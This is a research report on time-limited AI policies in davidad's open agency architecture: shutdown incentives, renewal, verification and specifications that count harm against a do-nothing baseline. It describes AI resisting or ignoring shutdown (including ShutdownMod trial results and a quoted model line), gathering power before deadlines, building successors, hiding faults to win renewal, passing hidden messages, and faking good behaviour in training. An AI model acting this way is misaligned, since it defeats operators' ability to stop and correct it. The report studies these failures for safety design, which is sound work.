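A deadline discourages an agent from gathering power only if the power would take too long to pay for itself. Suppose a policy produces one unit of output a day. It could instead spend its first k days gathering power, producing nothing, and then produce two units a day. Over T days, honest work yields T units and gathering power yields 2(T − k). Gathering power pays if

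2(T − k) > T, which means T > 2k

If k is 30 days, the threshold is 60 days, so a 7-day limit removes the incentive to resist shutdown but a 90-day limit does not. The last column of the table shows a faster agent that needs only 3 days.

| Time limit | Output from honest work | Output if gathering power takes 30 days | Output if it takes 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| 30 days | 30 | 0 | 54 |
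| 90 days | 90 | 120 | 174 |

For the faster agent, even a 7-day limit is slightly too long. The dividing line also depends on the size of the gain. If power multiplied output by ten, the 30-day agent would produce more by gathering power first under any limit above about 33 days. For very large gains, the dividing line approaches k, so the cautious choice is a limit shorter than the time needed to gather any useful power. Nobody knows k for a future AI system, and k presumably falls as systems improve, so a limit that is safe for one policy may not be safe for its replacement.

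davidad uses the example of a robot with ten minutes to fold laundry. If taking over the world takes at least a day, the robot has no reason to start. Drexler likewise warns that open-ended goals may motivate secret plans to gain power.

Defensive power can benefit the robot much sooner. davidad supposes that the robot could make itself safe from interference in two minutes. That would take a fifth of its working time, so it is worth doing if the robot thinks there is more than a 20% chance that someone will otherwise switch it off before it gets anything done.

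The calculation also limits what a timed policy can be used for. davidad accepts that the timer can't be applied directly to a task as large as saving the world, because any set of actions and any period sufficient for that would also be sufficient for taking control of the world. Taking control would help the agent keep its objective in place for the rest of its run, and if the designers had specified the objective badly, the damage could be hard to undo. He recommends using the timer to delegate short subtasks within a larger scheme. This restricts the open agency architecture, whose top-level policy is supposed to help end the acute risk period. The timer suits the brief task policies, but the safety of the top-level policy has to come mainly from its specification and proof.

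### Bargains and successors

A deadline on one agent doesn't apply to anyone else. In another version of the laundry example, a commenter imagined the robot building a second AI that would spend years acquiring resources. The robot could promise those resources to somebody in exchange for help with the laundry now. davidad agreed and added the problem to his list of caveats. He explained that the timer avoids creating a new reason to seek long-term power but doesn't remove reasons that the environment already supplies.

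One commenter suggested that short-lived agents with overlapping runs could trade with one another, so that the network as a whole gained power over years. None of the agents would need a long-term goal. This is speculative, but the architecture is meant to run many short-lived policies. A policy may also copy the human habit of planning for the distant future if designers reward it for behaving as a human would, even if its own run is short.

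The timed reward also gives an agent no reason to prefer successors that stop on time. It will build a long-lived successor if that is the easiest way to finish the job, much as the agent described by Soares and colleagues left the off switch out of its machinery. Goldstein and Robinson are less worried about successors. They argue that an AI building another AI faces the same danger humans do, that the new system may learn the wrong goal, so it will take care to build a safe one. Their argument is weaker for a timed agent, which loses nothing if its successor goes wrong after the deadline.

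Designers could count an agent as shut down only when everything it has built has also stopped. The main difficulty is then defining shutdown. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if the command arrives while it is putting up a building. Halting the machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but dismantling the building might keep part of the agent running for days. Shutdown is simpler for a grid policy that can hand over to another controller. The specification could also forbid the policy from starting new programs, so there would be none to track later.

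### Making sure of its own end

The penalty gives the agent a reason to make certain that it shuts down, which could lead it to seek control over the future. One commenter described an agent that suspects its shutdown might fail and could leave behind a second system to complete the shutdown. That system would need enough power to succeed after the deadline.

davidad answered that his proof assumes a policy that shuts down with certainty, so the agent needs no insurance. He acknowledged that a real mechanism will have some small probability ε of failing. His guess was that building a second system wouldn't be worth the trouble, as long as the designers don't demand more reliability than the mechanism can provide. In his notation, this means keeping 1/C at or above ε.

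Insurance that removes the failure probability is worth ε × C times the task's maximum reward to the agent. If ε is 1 in 1,000 and C is 1,000, davidad's condition holds, yet insurance is worth 24 points to the grid policy, as much as a perfect day's work. If ε is 1 in a million and C is unchanged, insurance is worth only 0.024 points. This suggests that the shutdown mechanism has to be far more reliable than davidad's condition requires.

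The commenter doubted that a tiny incentive would be harmless. An agent that has finished its task with half a day left has no larger gain to pursue, so it will pursue whatever small gain remains. davidad thought the timer might work well with a rule that stops the agent from pursuing such gains, for example by making it use as little energy as possible once it has reached the maximum score.

### Stopping before the deadline

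If the operator notices at noon that the policy is misbehaving and wants to stop it before its midnight deadline, the timed reward gives the policy no reason to cooperate. The policy can still earn points for another twelve hours, so it may resist if resisting takes little effort. After a commenter pointed this out, davidad revised his conclusion to say that the timer is hardly corrigibility at all, because the operator has no input once the policy is running. Kolly and Segerie's claim that the timer bypasses the corrigibility problem is true only if people can safely wait for the deadline.

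Current language models sometimes carry on in this situation. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut off recordings of software work at different points, inserted a request to stop, and recorded what a model did next. They ran 63,000 trials across seven models and six kinds of request. Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% on recordings of real developers at work. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three.

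In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of the failures to comply came after the model had verified the request's signature. Some models' outputs gave finishing or submitting their work first as the reason.

Two of the requests resemble the limits on a deployed policy. One was a scheduled shutdown. On the command-line tasks, models disobeyed it in 6.4% of trials, more often than any other request. The other told the model that it had used 95% of its budget of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and must stop immediately. Some models took this as a reason to hurry. Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In a smaller set of trials without signatures, models disobeyed the budget message in 20.6% of programming trials and 31.1% of command-line trials, compared with 0.9% and 3.1% for an emergency halt from a human overseer.

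In the main trials, models complied most reliably when the message said the requesting team had cancelled the task. This fits Google DeepMind's control experiment with finished tasks and gives modest support to the reasoning behind the timer. But Biyani and colleagues did not train any model with a timed reward, so their results describe the behaviour a timer would have to change. They also tested only software work and blocked the commands the models tried to run. They note that an agent that persuaded its operator never to ask for a shutdown would count as fully compliant.

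A timer does have one practical advantage over a stop message. If the deadline is fixed before deployment, an attacker has no message to forge. When the researchers hid false stop requests in data files and offered no signature check, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Qwen 3.8 27B obeyed none.

### Agents that don't mind when they stop

Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* proposes removing the incentive to resist an early stop by designing agents that have no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Ordinary indifference isn't enough. Suppose an agent prefers a long run that earns $2 to a long run that earns $1, and is indifferent between the $1 run and stopping early. It must then prefer the $2 run to stopping early, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown.

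Thornley therefore asks for a *preferential gap*, a lack of preference that remains even when one option gets a little better. For example, someone may have no preference between careers as an accountant and a clown, and still have none if the clown's salary rises by a dollar. Thornley's agents would have this gap between any two trajectories of different lengths, however large the improvement. They could still prefer a good 12-hour run to a bad 12-hour run, so they could do useful work.

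To handle uncertainty, Thornley adds a rule called *Timestep Dominance*: the agent prefers one option to another if it is at least as good for every possible shutdown time and better for some. In his example, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone or block it. If it leaves the button alone, it earns $1 in the first step and has a 10% chance of reaching a second step, where it earns $2 more. If it blocks the button, it earns nothing in the first step but has a 90% chance of reaching the second, where it earns $2. Leaving the button alone earns $1.20 on average and blocking it earns $1.80, so an ordinary agent blocks it. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time. If shutdown comes early, leaving the button alone earns $1 and blocking it earns nothing. If shutdown comes late, leaving it alone earns $3 and blocking it earns $2. Leaving the button alone is better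 in both cases, so the agent prefers it.

The argument works only if resisting shutdown has some downside for the agent, which is usually plausible because blocking a button takes time and effort. It doesn't cover accidental interference. Thornley imagines an agent that sets up a lemonade stand in the best spot for customers, which happens to be on top of the shutdown button.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested the training method in 2026, in small simulated worlds where an agent moves between squares, collects coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. According to Thorstad, the trained agents collected nearly as many coins as each game length allowed, and chose between the lengths almost at random. Thorstad objects that choosing at random wastes opportunities. If a longer game offers many more coins, a good agent should choose it, and the possible loss from not doing so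 has no upper limit.

That drawback looks smaller for a policy with a fixed term, since the operator sets the length of the run and the policy has no legitimate way to extend it. The preferences Thornley proposes could then make a policy willing to stop at any time before the deadline, which davidad's reward does not do. But the evidence so far comes from very simple worlds, and a grid policy would have many more ways to influence its own shutdown.

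Goldstein and Robinson take the opposite approach and make shutdown the AI's only final goal. People put an obstacle between the AI and its off switch, then remove the obstacle in exchange for work. For example, they could lock the switch in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. If the AI learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts down, which also warns people about its new ability.

Soares and colleagues had already warned that, under this approach, the AI may misbehave so that people switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers can make misbehaviour an ineffective way to get shut down. They could first reduce the AI's computing power so that it still runs but can no longer manipulate anyone. If that fails, people can adjust the design and try again. This is reasonable for their example, an AI that makes disturbing pictures when people ask for cute animals. It is less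 reassuring for a power grid, where the first failure might be a blackout. davidad's agent has less reason to provoke its operator, because it faces no penalty as long as it is off by the deadline.

### What does the network learn?

All of these proposals describe an agent that follows the objective its designers intended. Training produces a network that scored well in the situations it encountered, which doesn't guarantee that it follows that objective. davidad acknowledges that such a network might plan beyond its deadline in unfamiliar situations. Solving the finite-horizon equation exactly for every state would avoid this, but it would be far too slow for a policy with many sensors and possible actions.

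Thornley describes two ways that training an agent not to interfere with its shutdown button could fail, and both apply to a timer. The agent may learn to avoid only the kinds of interference that its trainers punished, and discover another kind later. Or, if it has a different goal and understands that it is in training, it may behave well until deployment so that training doesn't change that goal.

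The open agency architecture deals with this by checking the finished network. In the comments on the 2022 post, davidad argued that model checking could rule out behaviour that violates the specification in unfamiliar situations, whatever its cause. The specification for the grid policy could require the policy to shut down within 24 hours with a given probability. If the checker accepts a proof of this, the guarantee no longer depends on the policy's objective.

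The timed reward would still be worth having, because it steers training toward policies that pass the check and reduces the pressure to find gaps in the world model. Soares and colleagues make a related argument against building an agent that has a reason to resist shutdown and then blocking its options one by one. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

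Even with a time limit, a policy can have a reason to resist shutdown if training rewards it for being renewed. A commenter suggested that an agent could pause by default while people decided whether to let it continue. davidad replied that his architecture already works this way, but added that the training process must not pass credit from the continued run back to the agent deciding whether to pause. Suppose the grid policy runs on Monday and may be renewed for Tuesday. If Tuesday's points count when the trainers evaluate Monday's decisions, training rewards decisions that lead to renewal, and the policy might hide a fault on Monday to get renewed. To prevent this, the trainers have to score Monday's run only on Monday's results.

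## How long may a policy run, and what happens when it expires?

The proposals differ widely on how long a policy should run. In 2022, davidad suggested "some number of decades" for the top-level policy and a very short time for each task policy. Four months later, in a text that davidad proofread, Kolly and Segerie gave the examples of a week for the top-level policy and a minute for a task policy.

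The 2022 and 2023 figures may describe different things. The 2022 figure seems to cover the whole period in which people need a stop-gap, while the 2023 figure is how long people must wait before they can restart everything. One arrangement could include both, though neither text proposes it: the coalition commits to the project for twenty years, but no single policy runs for more than a week. This arrangement would limit lock-in only if people were really free to refuse a renewal.

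In a later 2024 edition of his ARIA thesis, Dalrymple asks for finite-horizon guarantees but doesn't say how long the horizon should be, and Ammann sets no expiry or renewal period in the 2026 ARIA thesis. Dalrymple did estimate how long the whole effort might take, hoping that AI used only under quantitative guarantees could make the risk from rogue AI acceptable within 15 years, and assuming ten years in a model of whether rival developers would cooperate. If each policy ran for a week, ten years would require about 520 renewals.

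### Short and long runs

A world model goes out of date. Among the energy jobs the programme might take on, Dalrymple lists keeping network models current, for instance when people install rooftop solar panels. Suppose the proof for a grid policy covers evening demand up to 5% away from the forecast. (Figures in this and later worked examples are illustrative unless a source is named.) The forecast is wrong by up to 2% on the first day, and unrecorded panels and heaters add 0.1 percentage points of error a week. The proof stops covering the real grid after (5 − 2) / 0.1 = 30 weeks. The engineers could extend this to 80 weeks by widening the range to 10%, but fewer policies would pass verification.

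Specifications, too, are adequate only for a limited time. Kolly and Segerie report that davidad is optimistic about finding requirements that keep people safe for a few weeks, until somebody finds a better solution. They warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky, since the policy would have so much influence. This supports a run of a week, their figure, better than the decades he mentions. A short run also lets people correct mistakes sooner and gives the policy less time to benefit from gathering power.

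Whether a short run is easier to prove safe depends on the system. If a small uncertainty about the state of the grid grows by 5% an hour, it triples in a day and grows more than 3,000-fold in a week. A proof for a week-long run would then have to cover almost any state of the grid. In a system with good feedback, however, disturbances die away. One kind of certificate on Dalrymple's list, the contraction metric, proves that neighbouring trajectories move closer together. With such a certificate, a week-long run may be only slightly harder to prove safe than a day-long one.

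Long runs suit projects that take years, such as planning new transmission lines and managing research portfolios, which are among Dalrymple's possible applications. Suppose that replacing an old transformer takes 3 points off the grid policy's score this week and adds 0.1 points a week for ten years. The gains total 52 points, but if scoring ends on Sunday, only the first 0.1 counts and the policy leaves the transformer alone. The designers could add a score for the condition of the grid at the end of the week, but this would give the policy an incentive to influence what happens after its term, and a carelessly designed score could reward control over the future as readily as a good transformer. A safer method is for people to plan the project themselves and write each week's share into the specification. For example, they could require the policy to keep a line free on Tuesday so that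 a crew can work on it.

Each renewal also costs money for computing power and experts' time, and something can go wrong in the changeover. Kolly and Segerie criticise the plan for its high "alignment tax", the extra resources needed to build an AI system safely, and expect that the major laboratories would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year. Much of these resources would go into the first world model, which later renewals can reuse.

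A simple formula shows how these costs trade off. Let c be the cost of one renewal, and suppose that the weekly cost of relying on an ageing model rises by d every week. Over a term of T weeks, the average weekly cost is

c / T + d × T / 2

which is lowest when T = √(2c / d). If c is 8 and d is 1, the best term is four weeks, with an average cost of 4 a week. A one-week term and a sixteen-week term both cost 8.5. Cutting the cost of a renewal to a quarter halves the best term, so cheaper proofs would let people renew more often. The formula leaves out lock-in and catastrophes, which are good reasons to choose a shorter term than it recommends.

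At the other extreme, one-minute policies expire too quickly for people to approve each one. A single battery would need 10,080 of them a week. Kolly and Segerie have the top-level policy write the specifications for these policies, which then train in detailed simulations of small parts of the world model. Dalrymple, however, wants people to make a "go/no-go" decision about any new deployment. These proposals are compatible only if people approve a class of task policies in advance, such as every policy that provably keeps the battery between 20% and 80% full and stops within a minute. The checker could then admit each policy without asking anyone. This too is a reconstruction, and it makes the definition of the class as important as any single certificate.

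### A renewal, step by step

None of these documents describes a renewal from beginning to end. Most of the steps below appear in the posts or the ARIA theses, but their order and how each prepares the next are this report's reconstruction. The example is a one-week grid policy that expires at midnight on Sunday.

Before midnight, the policy brings the grid to a state in which another controller can safely take over. Kolly and Segerie describe a reward that turns negative unless the agent stops and moves "gracefully to a shutdown state". For the grid, this could mean half-full batteries, spare capacity in every region and no switching operation under way. A certificate can cover this condition. Dalrymple wants proofs that if condition A holds at time t₀, the probability of condition B at time t₁ lies between two bounds:

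l ≤ P(B at t₁ | A at t₀) ≤ u

Here B would be the resting state at midnight on Sunday. B has to guarantee the starting condition that the next policy's proof assumes. Otherwise the new policy would take over a grid that its certificate doesn't cover.

A backup controller then runs the grid until the next policy is ready. Dalrymple intended the backup for failed verifications, so its use in a planned gap is an inference. If the renewal takes two days, the backup has to be safe for two days, and electricity may cost more in the meantime because the backup gives up performance for stronger guarantees. The operator could instead avoid the gap by starting the renewal on Friday and switching directly to the new policy on Sunday night, but the new proof would then use Friday's model of the grid.

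If the week went badly, people can delete the policy and start again, which Kolly and Segerie say helps with "buggy malfunctions, rather than misalignment". Deleting the policy doesn't undo its effects, however. Before the operator could bring back last month's policy, the checker would have to test it against the current model, because its certificate described last month's grid.

The engineers next correct the world model. Dalrymple's plans include AI tools that update the model's estimates using measurements from a working system, and people who audit every *patch*, a small recorded change to the model. A patch might add 3,000 newly electrified homes to a district. According to an annex that Dalrymple largely wrote for Kolly and Segerie's explanation, each patch is meant to be small enough for one expert to understand fully.

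Ordinary version-control software compares lines of text, so it can miss conflicts between patches. Suppose one engineer records that a power line is closed for repairs, while another, in a different file, raises the power that line carries. The software accepts both edits. Ammann plans a system that stores models as structured objects and identifies the constraint that two edits break together, in this case that a closed line carries no power. It would also keep abandoned versions so that later reviewers could see what people had tried.

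When the model changes, the specification may no longer fit it. davidad uses the word *rebase* for adapting the specification to the new model. The term comes from the version-control program Git, where it means reapplying a set of changes to a newer version of the files. For example, a rule about "the hospital" needs rebasing if the new model splits the hospital into a main building and a clinic with its own generator.

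If the new model only adds detail, software could do the rebasing. Let f be a function that turns each new state into its old, coarser description. A new trajectory is acceptable if f turns it into one that was acceptable before. This may not work if the new model drops or reorganises an old concept, because there may be no suitable f. Even when f exists, the rebased specification ignores the added detail. Suppose the engineers add homes with breathing machines, which they had left out of the old model. The function f removes this detail, so the rebased specification protects those homes no better than the old one did. Somebody has to notice that the new detail matters and write a new requirement.

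Once the prover has found a new certificate, people decide whether to redeploy. Dalrymple's "go/no-go" decision is meant to ensure that expected benefits exceed risks. A policy with an updated model and certificate seems to count as a new deployment, though he doesn't discuss renewals. The 2022 design also includes a comparison with a world without the policy, and that baseline changes over time. For the first deployment, it is the grid as engineers already run it. By the fiftieth renewal, it may be an abrupt return to manual control by people who haven't practised for a year, which makes the policy look better even if it hasn't improved.

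Finally, the operator has to confirm that the certificate belongs to the policy about to be deployed. Ammann notes that anyone relying on a proof needs good reason to think it concerns the system in question. The certificate could therefore name the exact versions of the policy, model and specification, and an expiry date, though this detail is a reconstruction. Dalrymple also lists, as a stretch goal, software that turns a verified network into a program with high assurance that the program computes exactly the same function.

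### Reusing an old proof

Weekly renewal would be impractical if every proof had to start from scratch, but some changes need no new proof. A guarantee that holds for every distribution in a credal set also holds for every distribution in any subset of it. So if a week of measurements only rules out some possibilities, the old proof of what the policy does from a given starting condition remains valid. The engineers have to do more proof work if they learn that the true distribution was outside the set, change the policy, or tighten the specification.

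An old proof may also have slack. Suppose the limit on the probability of a blackout is 3 in 10,000 and the proof gives 2.5 in 10,000. If a patch changes the probabilities of the next state by at most δ at each step, then that probability changes by at most n × δ over n steps. With 24 hourly steps, the slack of 0.00005 covers changes of up to about 2 in a million per step. Most useful patches are larger than that, so slack alone won't save much work.

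The prover can save more work by reusing the structure of the old proof. A finished branch-and-bound proof divides the input space into regions, each with its own bound. After a small change to the network, the prover can start with the old regions, recalculate their bounds and divide only the regions where the bound now fails. Suppose the first search tested 200,000 regions and the finished proof contains 10,000. For the renewal, the prover retests those 10,000. If 300 fail and each needs 20 further tests, the renewal takes 16,000 tests in total, about a twelfth of the original number. Specialists in neural networks call this approach *incremental verification*.

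The saving depends on the new network resembling the old one. If the developers train a policy from scratch, its weights may be so different that the old regions are useless. They therefore have a reason to make small adjustments to the existing policy instead. But an adjusted policy can keep hidden faults that fresh training might have removed, and it is better able to continue something its predecessor began. An operator might accept adjustments for most renewals and have a new policy trained from scratch now and then.

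Other certificates are easier to carry over. A *Lyapunov function* assigns each state a number, like a measure of stored energy, and proves stability if that number keeps falling as the system settles. Checking such a function takes much less computation than finding one, so after a patch the prover can first test whether the old function still works. Ammann plans to store certificates beside the world models they certify and, when a certificate fails, to give the counterexample to the AI searching for the next one.

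She also wants the checking itself to be incremental, so that adding facts to the database "doesn't force re-checking the entire database". Adding a fact is the easy case, because in ordinary logic a new fact never makes an old theorem false. But many patches replace a fact, for example by lowering a line's capacity, and the system then has to find every theorem that used the old value. Engineers can limit the search by dividing the proof into modules. If the proof for the northern region assumes only that imports from the south stay below 500 megawatts, it remains valid after any change in the south that keeps imports below that limit. One open question from the programme's first workshop, in December 2023, was how to build a proof of global safety from proofs about the parts.

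Incremental checking can let an invalid certificate pass if the database fails to record that a theorem depends on a changed fact, because the checker then skips that theorem. Incremental searching doesn't carry this risk. If the prover reuses the wrong part of an old proof, the checker rejects the result and only time is lost. With incremental checking, people therefore have to trust the dependency records too. A full check at each renewal would avoid this, and may be practical if the checker is small and fast. Ammann's design was still a plan in May 2026, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

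### Adding up the risk

A bound on one run means little until people know how many runs there will be. If each run causes harm with probability at most p, whatever happened in earlier runs, then the probability of harm in n runs is at most

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Dalrymple's example specification in the 2024 thesis limits risk to 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) but doesn't say how long the run lasts. If each policy ran for a week, this limit would allow a risk of up to 0.5% a year and 5% over ten years. In the running example, the daily limit of 3 in 10,000 on the risk of a hospital losing power allows a risk of up to 10% a year.

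In a comment on lock-in, davidad gives one catastrophic event per millennium as an example of a reasonable threshold. Spread evenly, that comes to 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ a week, about a fifth of the limit in the thesis. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the thesis example is about anyone being harmed at all. Comparing them still shows how much the length of a run matters.

| Length of each run | Risk allowed in a year if each run has a limit of 10⁻⁴ | Limit per run for one event per millennium |
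|---|---|---|
| One minute | Almost 100% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| One day | 3.6% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One week | 0.5% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One year | 0.01% | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

The one-minute limit applies to a single chain of task policies. If a grid had 100 batteries, each with its own chain, the limit for each chain would have to be a hundred times stricter. A shorter term therefore requires a stronger proof for each run, though it also gives people more chances to correct mistakes.

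Dalrymple's model of cooperation between developers assumes a 0.6% chance of an accident if everyone chooses the safe design. Keeping the total risk that low over ten years of weekly policies would require a limit of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per week.

An operator could treat the yearly risk as a budget and divide it unevenly. If the budget is 1 in 1,000 and a week of severe storms uses 2 in 10,000, that leaves 8 in 10,000 for the other 51 weeks, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ each. This works only if somebody tracks how much of the budget has been used from one renewal to the next. It also requires a numerical risk figure for every run, which the weakest verifiers that Dalrymple accepted don't provide.

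The formula assumes that the world model is right. If there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out a serious weakness in the grid, every weekly proof shares that same 1% doubt. Fifty-two renewals don't create fifty-two separate risks, and the doubt shrinks only if somebody learns something new about the grid between renewals.

Side effects can accumulate in the same way. If the specification lets each policy take control of another 1% of the region's generating capacity, measured from the start of its own run, a year of weekly renewals could put 52% under AI control without violating the specification. Hidden messages could also accumulate. davidad suggests that a capacity of 2 bits a day for such messages might be acceptable. That is 14 bits in a week but about 7,300 bits in ten years, enough for about 900 characters of text if successive policies could continue one another's message.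 Some limits therefore have to cover the whole series of runs, measured from the original starting point.

### When renewal becomes routine

A time limit on a policy protects people only if they sometimes refuse to renew it. Suppose one renewal in 200 contains a serious fault that a careful reviewer could find. If the policy is renewed weekly, reviewers will go almost four years on average between such faults. Each uneventful week makes a close reading seem less worthwhile, and a valid certificate gives reviewers another reason to approve.

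Expiry dates in law can also be removed or repeatedly extended. The US Congress gave several of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date, made most of them permanent in 2006, and repeatedly extended the others until they lapsed in 2020. This gives some reason to doubt that a deadline alone will make people reconsider, although politics differs from engineering and the 2020 lapse shows that an expiry date can still matter after many extensions.

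The material is also hard to review. A commenter on the 2022 post objected that people are bad at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long. davidad replied that at least three people had reviewed every one of the several billion lines in Google's code. He hoped that AI assistants could help, but warned that their output is often untruthful, so reading it can't replace understanding the formal text. Google's practice shows that organisations can keep up routine review on a very large scale, but it is weaker evidence that reviewers notice what is missing, such as the patients with breathing machines. A reviewer who sees only this week's patches is especially unlikely to notice an omission from the first version.

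Ammann wants tools that direct people's attention to where it is most needed and let them trace why somebody made a change. Such tools would help with weekly patches. To find old omissions, the operator could add a slower review, perhaps once a year, in which a new group examines the whole specification without assuming that earlier approvals were right. The operator could also insert known faults into some of the proposals and count how many the reviewers catch, to check whether the weekly review still works.

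Refusing to renew a policy must also be practical. If the backup controller hasn't run the grid for two years, nobody will want to rely on it when demand is high, and the vote to renew becomes a formality. Running the backup for a few hours at every renewal would make the grid somewhat less efficient, but it would keep the equipment and staff ready to take over if renewal is refused.

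## How is a limit on side effects written down?

At every renewal, the checker needs an exact statement to test the policy against. A ban on all harm would be impossible to meet, because on most days somebody in a large region gets hurt whatever the AI does. The example specification in the 2024 thesis by Dalrymple therefore counts only the harm that the AI adds:

E over ω ∼ Ω of [∃ v : V, Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω))] < 10⁻⁴

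The limit requires a probability of less than 1 in 10,000 that someone is harmed who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Ammann still uses a bound of this kind as an example in the 2026 thesis.

### The formula, symbol by symbol

The symbol ω represents one possible outcome for everything the world model doesn't determine, such as when a storm arrives, which cable fails and when people switch on their kettles. Ω is the probability distribution over values of ω. S appears to be the place in the model where a controller fits, and the arrow ↦ denotes inserting one there. Given a controller and a value of ω, the world model produces a single trajectory.

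Harmed(v) is a yes-or-no test of what happens to person v along that trajectory. In the grid example, it might be true if v's breathing machine loses power for more than five minutes. *A list of core AI safety problems* places most of the difficulty in connecting human concepts, such as harm, to the physical events an AI can influence.

A time limit makes the definition easier to write. A commenter on the list imagined robots that take the world apart and feed a record of it into a vast calculation. Whether that is a catastrophe depends on the moral value of the calculation, which nobody knows how to specify. davidad answered that the protection is meant to be temporary, so the specification doesn't have to include a way to evaluate every possible future.

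The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not", so the expression in brackets is true if v is harmed with the AI in control but not with DoNothing in its place. Both runs use the same ω, so v faces the same storm and the same cable fault each time. ∃ v : V means that there is at least one such person in the population V. E takes the average over ω, counting 1 when such a person exists and 0 otherwise, which gives the probability that one exists. If the engineers can't agree on Ω, the limit has to hold for every distribution in a credal set.

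Suppose a model of the grid has 100,000 equally likely scenarios. (The figures in this and later examples are illustrative.) With the AI in control, one person is harmed in each of 40 scenarios. When the engineers rerun those 40 with DoNothing, 35 of the same people are still harmed. That leaves 5 scenarios in 100,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is half the limit, so the policy passes. A rule that counted every harm would give 4 × 10⁻⁴ and reject the policy for harms caused by the weather.

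This comparison requires more than accurate frequencies. Suppose the engineers know only that somebody is harmed in 40 of 100,000 scenarios with the AI and in 35 of 100,000 without it. If the same 35 people are harmed in both cases, the AI adds harm in 5 scenarios and passes. If there is no overlap, it adds harm in all 40 and fails. More data on how often people are harmed can't show how large the overlap is, because nobody can be observed in the same storm both with and without the AI. The model has to represent causes well enough to predict what would have happened to the same person in the case that wasn't observed. *Structural causal models* do this, and Dalrymple lists them among the modelling languages he wants to unify.

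### Harms that don't count

The specification can always be satisfied, because a policy that does nothing passes. Its two runs are identical, so the probability that someone is harmed in one but not the other is exactly zero. But harms by omission don't count. If a policy could have prevented a hospital blackout by charging a battery at noon but left it empty, the blackout doesn't count against the policy, because it would also have happened if the policy had done nothing. davidad accepts this in his comments, writing that "omission of beneficial actions is not a counterfactual impact". The reason to charge the battery has to come from the policy's task.

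Preventing harm to some people does not offset harm to others either. Suppose somebody is harmed in 500 of the 100,000 scenarios under the present engineers, and the AI reduces this to 40. If, in 15 of those 40, the person harmed would have been safe under the engineers, the figure is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ and the policy fails, although it has cut the risk by 92%. Many people would want such a rule for a surgeon, who may not kill one patient to save five. The rule is harder to defend for a power grid during a shortage, when every way of sharing the remaining electricity leaves somebody worse off than another way would.

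A yes-or-no test also doesn't measure how bad a harm is. If a storm would have cut off v's breathing machine for six minutes and the AI cuts it off for six hours, v counts as harmed in both runs and the test ignores the extra hours. A scenario with a thousand new victims also counts the same as a scenario with one. An operator could address both problems by defining several grades of harm and setting a separate limit for each, with a much stricter limit for large accidents.

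The formula can also miss harm to someone the AI saved earlier. Suppose a patient would have died in a blackout at noon, but the AI prevents the blackout. At six o'clock, the AI causes an accident that kills the same patient. The patient dies in both runs, so the formula doesn't count the death. To count such deaths, the specification could compare each of the AI's actions with doing nothing from that moment on.

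The later 2024 edition of the thesis hints at a broader approach. Dalrymple refers readers to work by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and colleagues on quantifying harm, and he adds regret to what a specification language should be able to calculate. *Regret* is the difference between what a policy achieved and the best that any available policy could have achieved in the same circumstances. A limit on regret would count the uncharged battery against the AI. But checking that limit would require establishing how well the best policy would have done, which is much harder than establishing what happens with the AI switched off.

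"Switched off" needs a definition because a grid with no controller would soon collapse, and almost any policy looks harmless compared with that. The sensible *do-nothing baseline* is the grid under whoever would run it in the AI's absence. The August 2023 list uses a wider baseline, a status quo in which no powerful AI systems take any actions. If another company's AI already runs the gas network, the thesis's formula would replace only the grid policy, but the list's baseline would remove the other AI too. The grid policy could then be penalised for changes that the other AI made.

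### The five-part recipe

A policy can also rearrange a whole region without injuring anyone. To discourage this, *A list of core AI safety problems* gives a five-part recipe for the score that a policy is meant to maximise. The aim is to make the task so limited that a search can find a plan with the highest possible score, so that further effort cannot improve on it.

The method begins with a performance measure that either has a highest and a lowest value or is simply yes or no. Without an upper bound, a tiny chance of an enormous success could outweigh a near-certain ordinary one. The measure applies to the entire trajectory, so a policy that leaves a town without power all afternoon can't receive the top score just because the power is on at midnight.

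The probability of success then counts only up to a cap, such as 98%, and a penalty applies to any divergence from the do-nothing baseline. Finally, the world model treats human decisions with Knightian uncertainty. The list states all this in words. One formula that fits is

score = min(P(success), 0.98) − λ × D

where D measures the divergence and λ is a weight that the designers choose.

Suppose an evening without blackouts counts as success and λ is 0.001. The gentle plan in the table shifts the charging times of a few batteries. The forceful plan seizes all the region's spare generating capacity.

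| Plan | Chance of success | Divergence D | Score without the cap | Score with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 90% | 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Gentle | 98.5% | 1 | 0.984 | 0.979 |
| Forceful | 99.9% | 10 | 0.989 | 0.970 |

Without the cap, the forceful plan scores higher because its extra 1.4 percentage points of reliability outweigh its extra penalty. The designers could reverse this by raising λ above about 0.0016, but to choose that number they would have to know how disruptive the forceful plan is, and a capable AI may find plans they never imagined. With the cap, both plans get the same credit for success, so the gentle plan scores higher for any λ above zero. The penalty is still necessary because the two plans would tie without it.

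The cap works only if a gentle plan can reach it. If the best gentle plan succeeded 95% of the time, it would score 0.949, and the forceful plan would score higher, at 0.970. The designers therefore have to set the cap at a level that gentle plans can achieve, and they may not know that level in advance. They also have to avoid setting λ too high, because above 0.08, doing nothing scores higher than the gentle plan.

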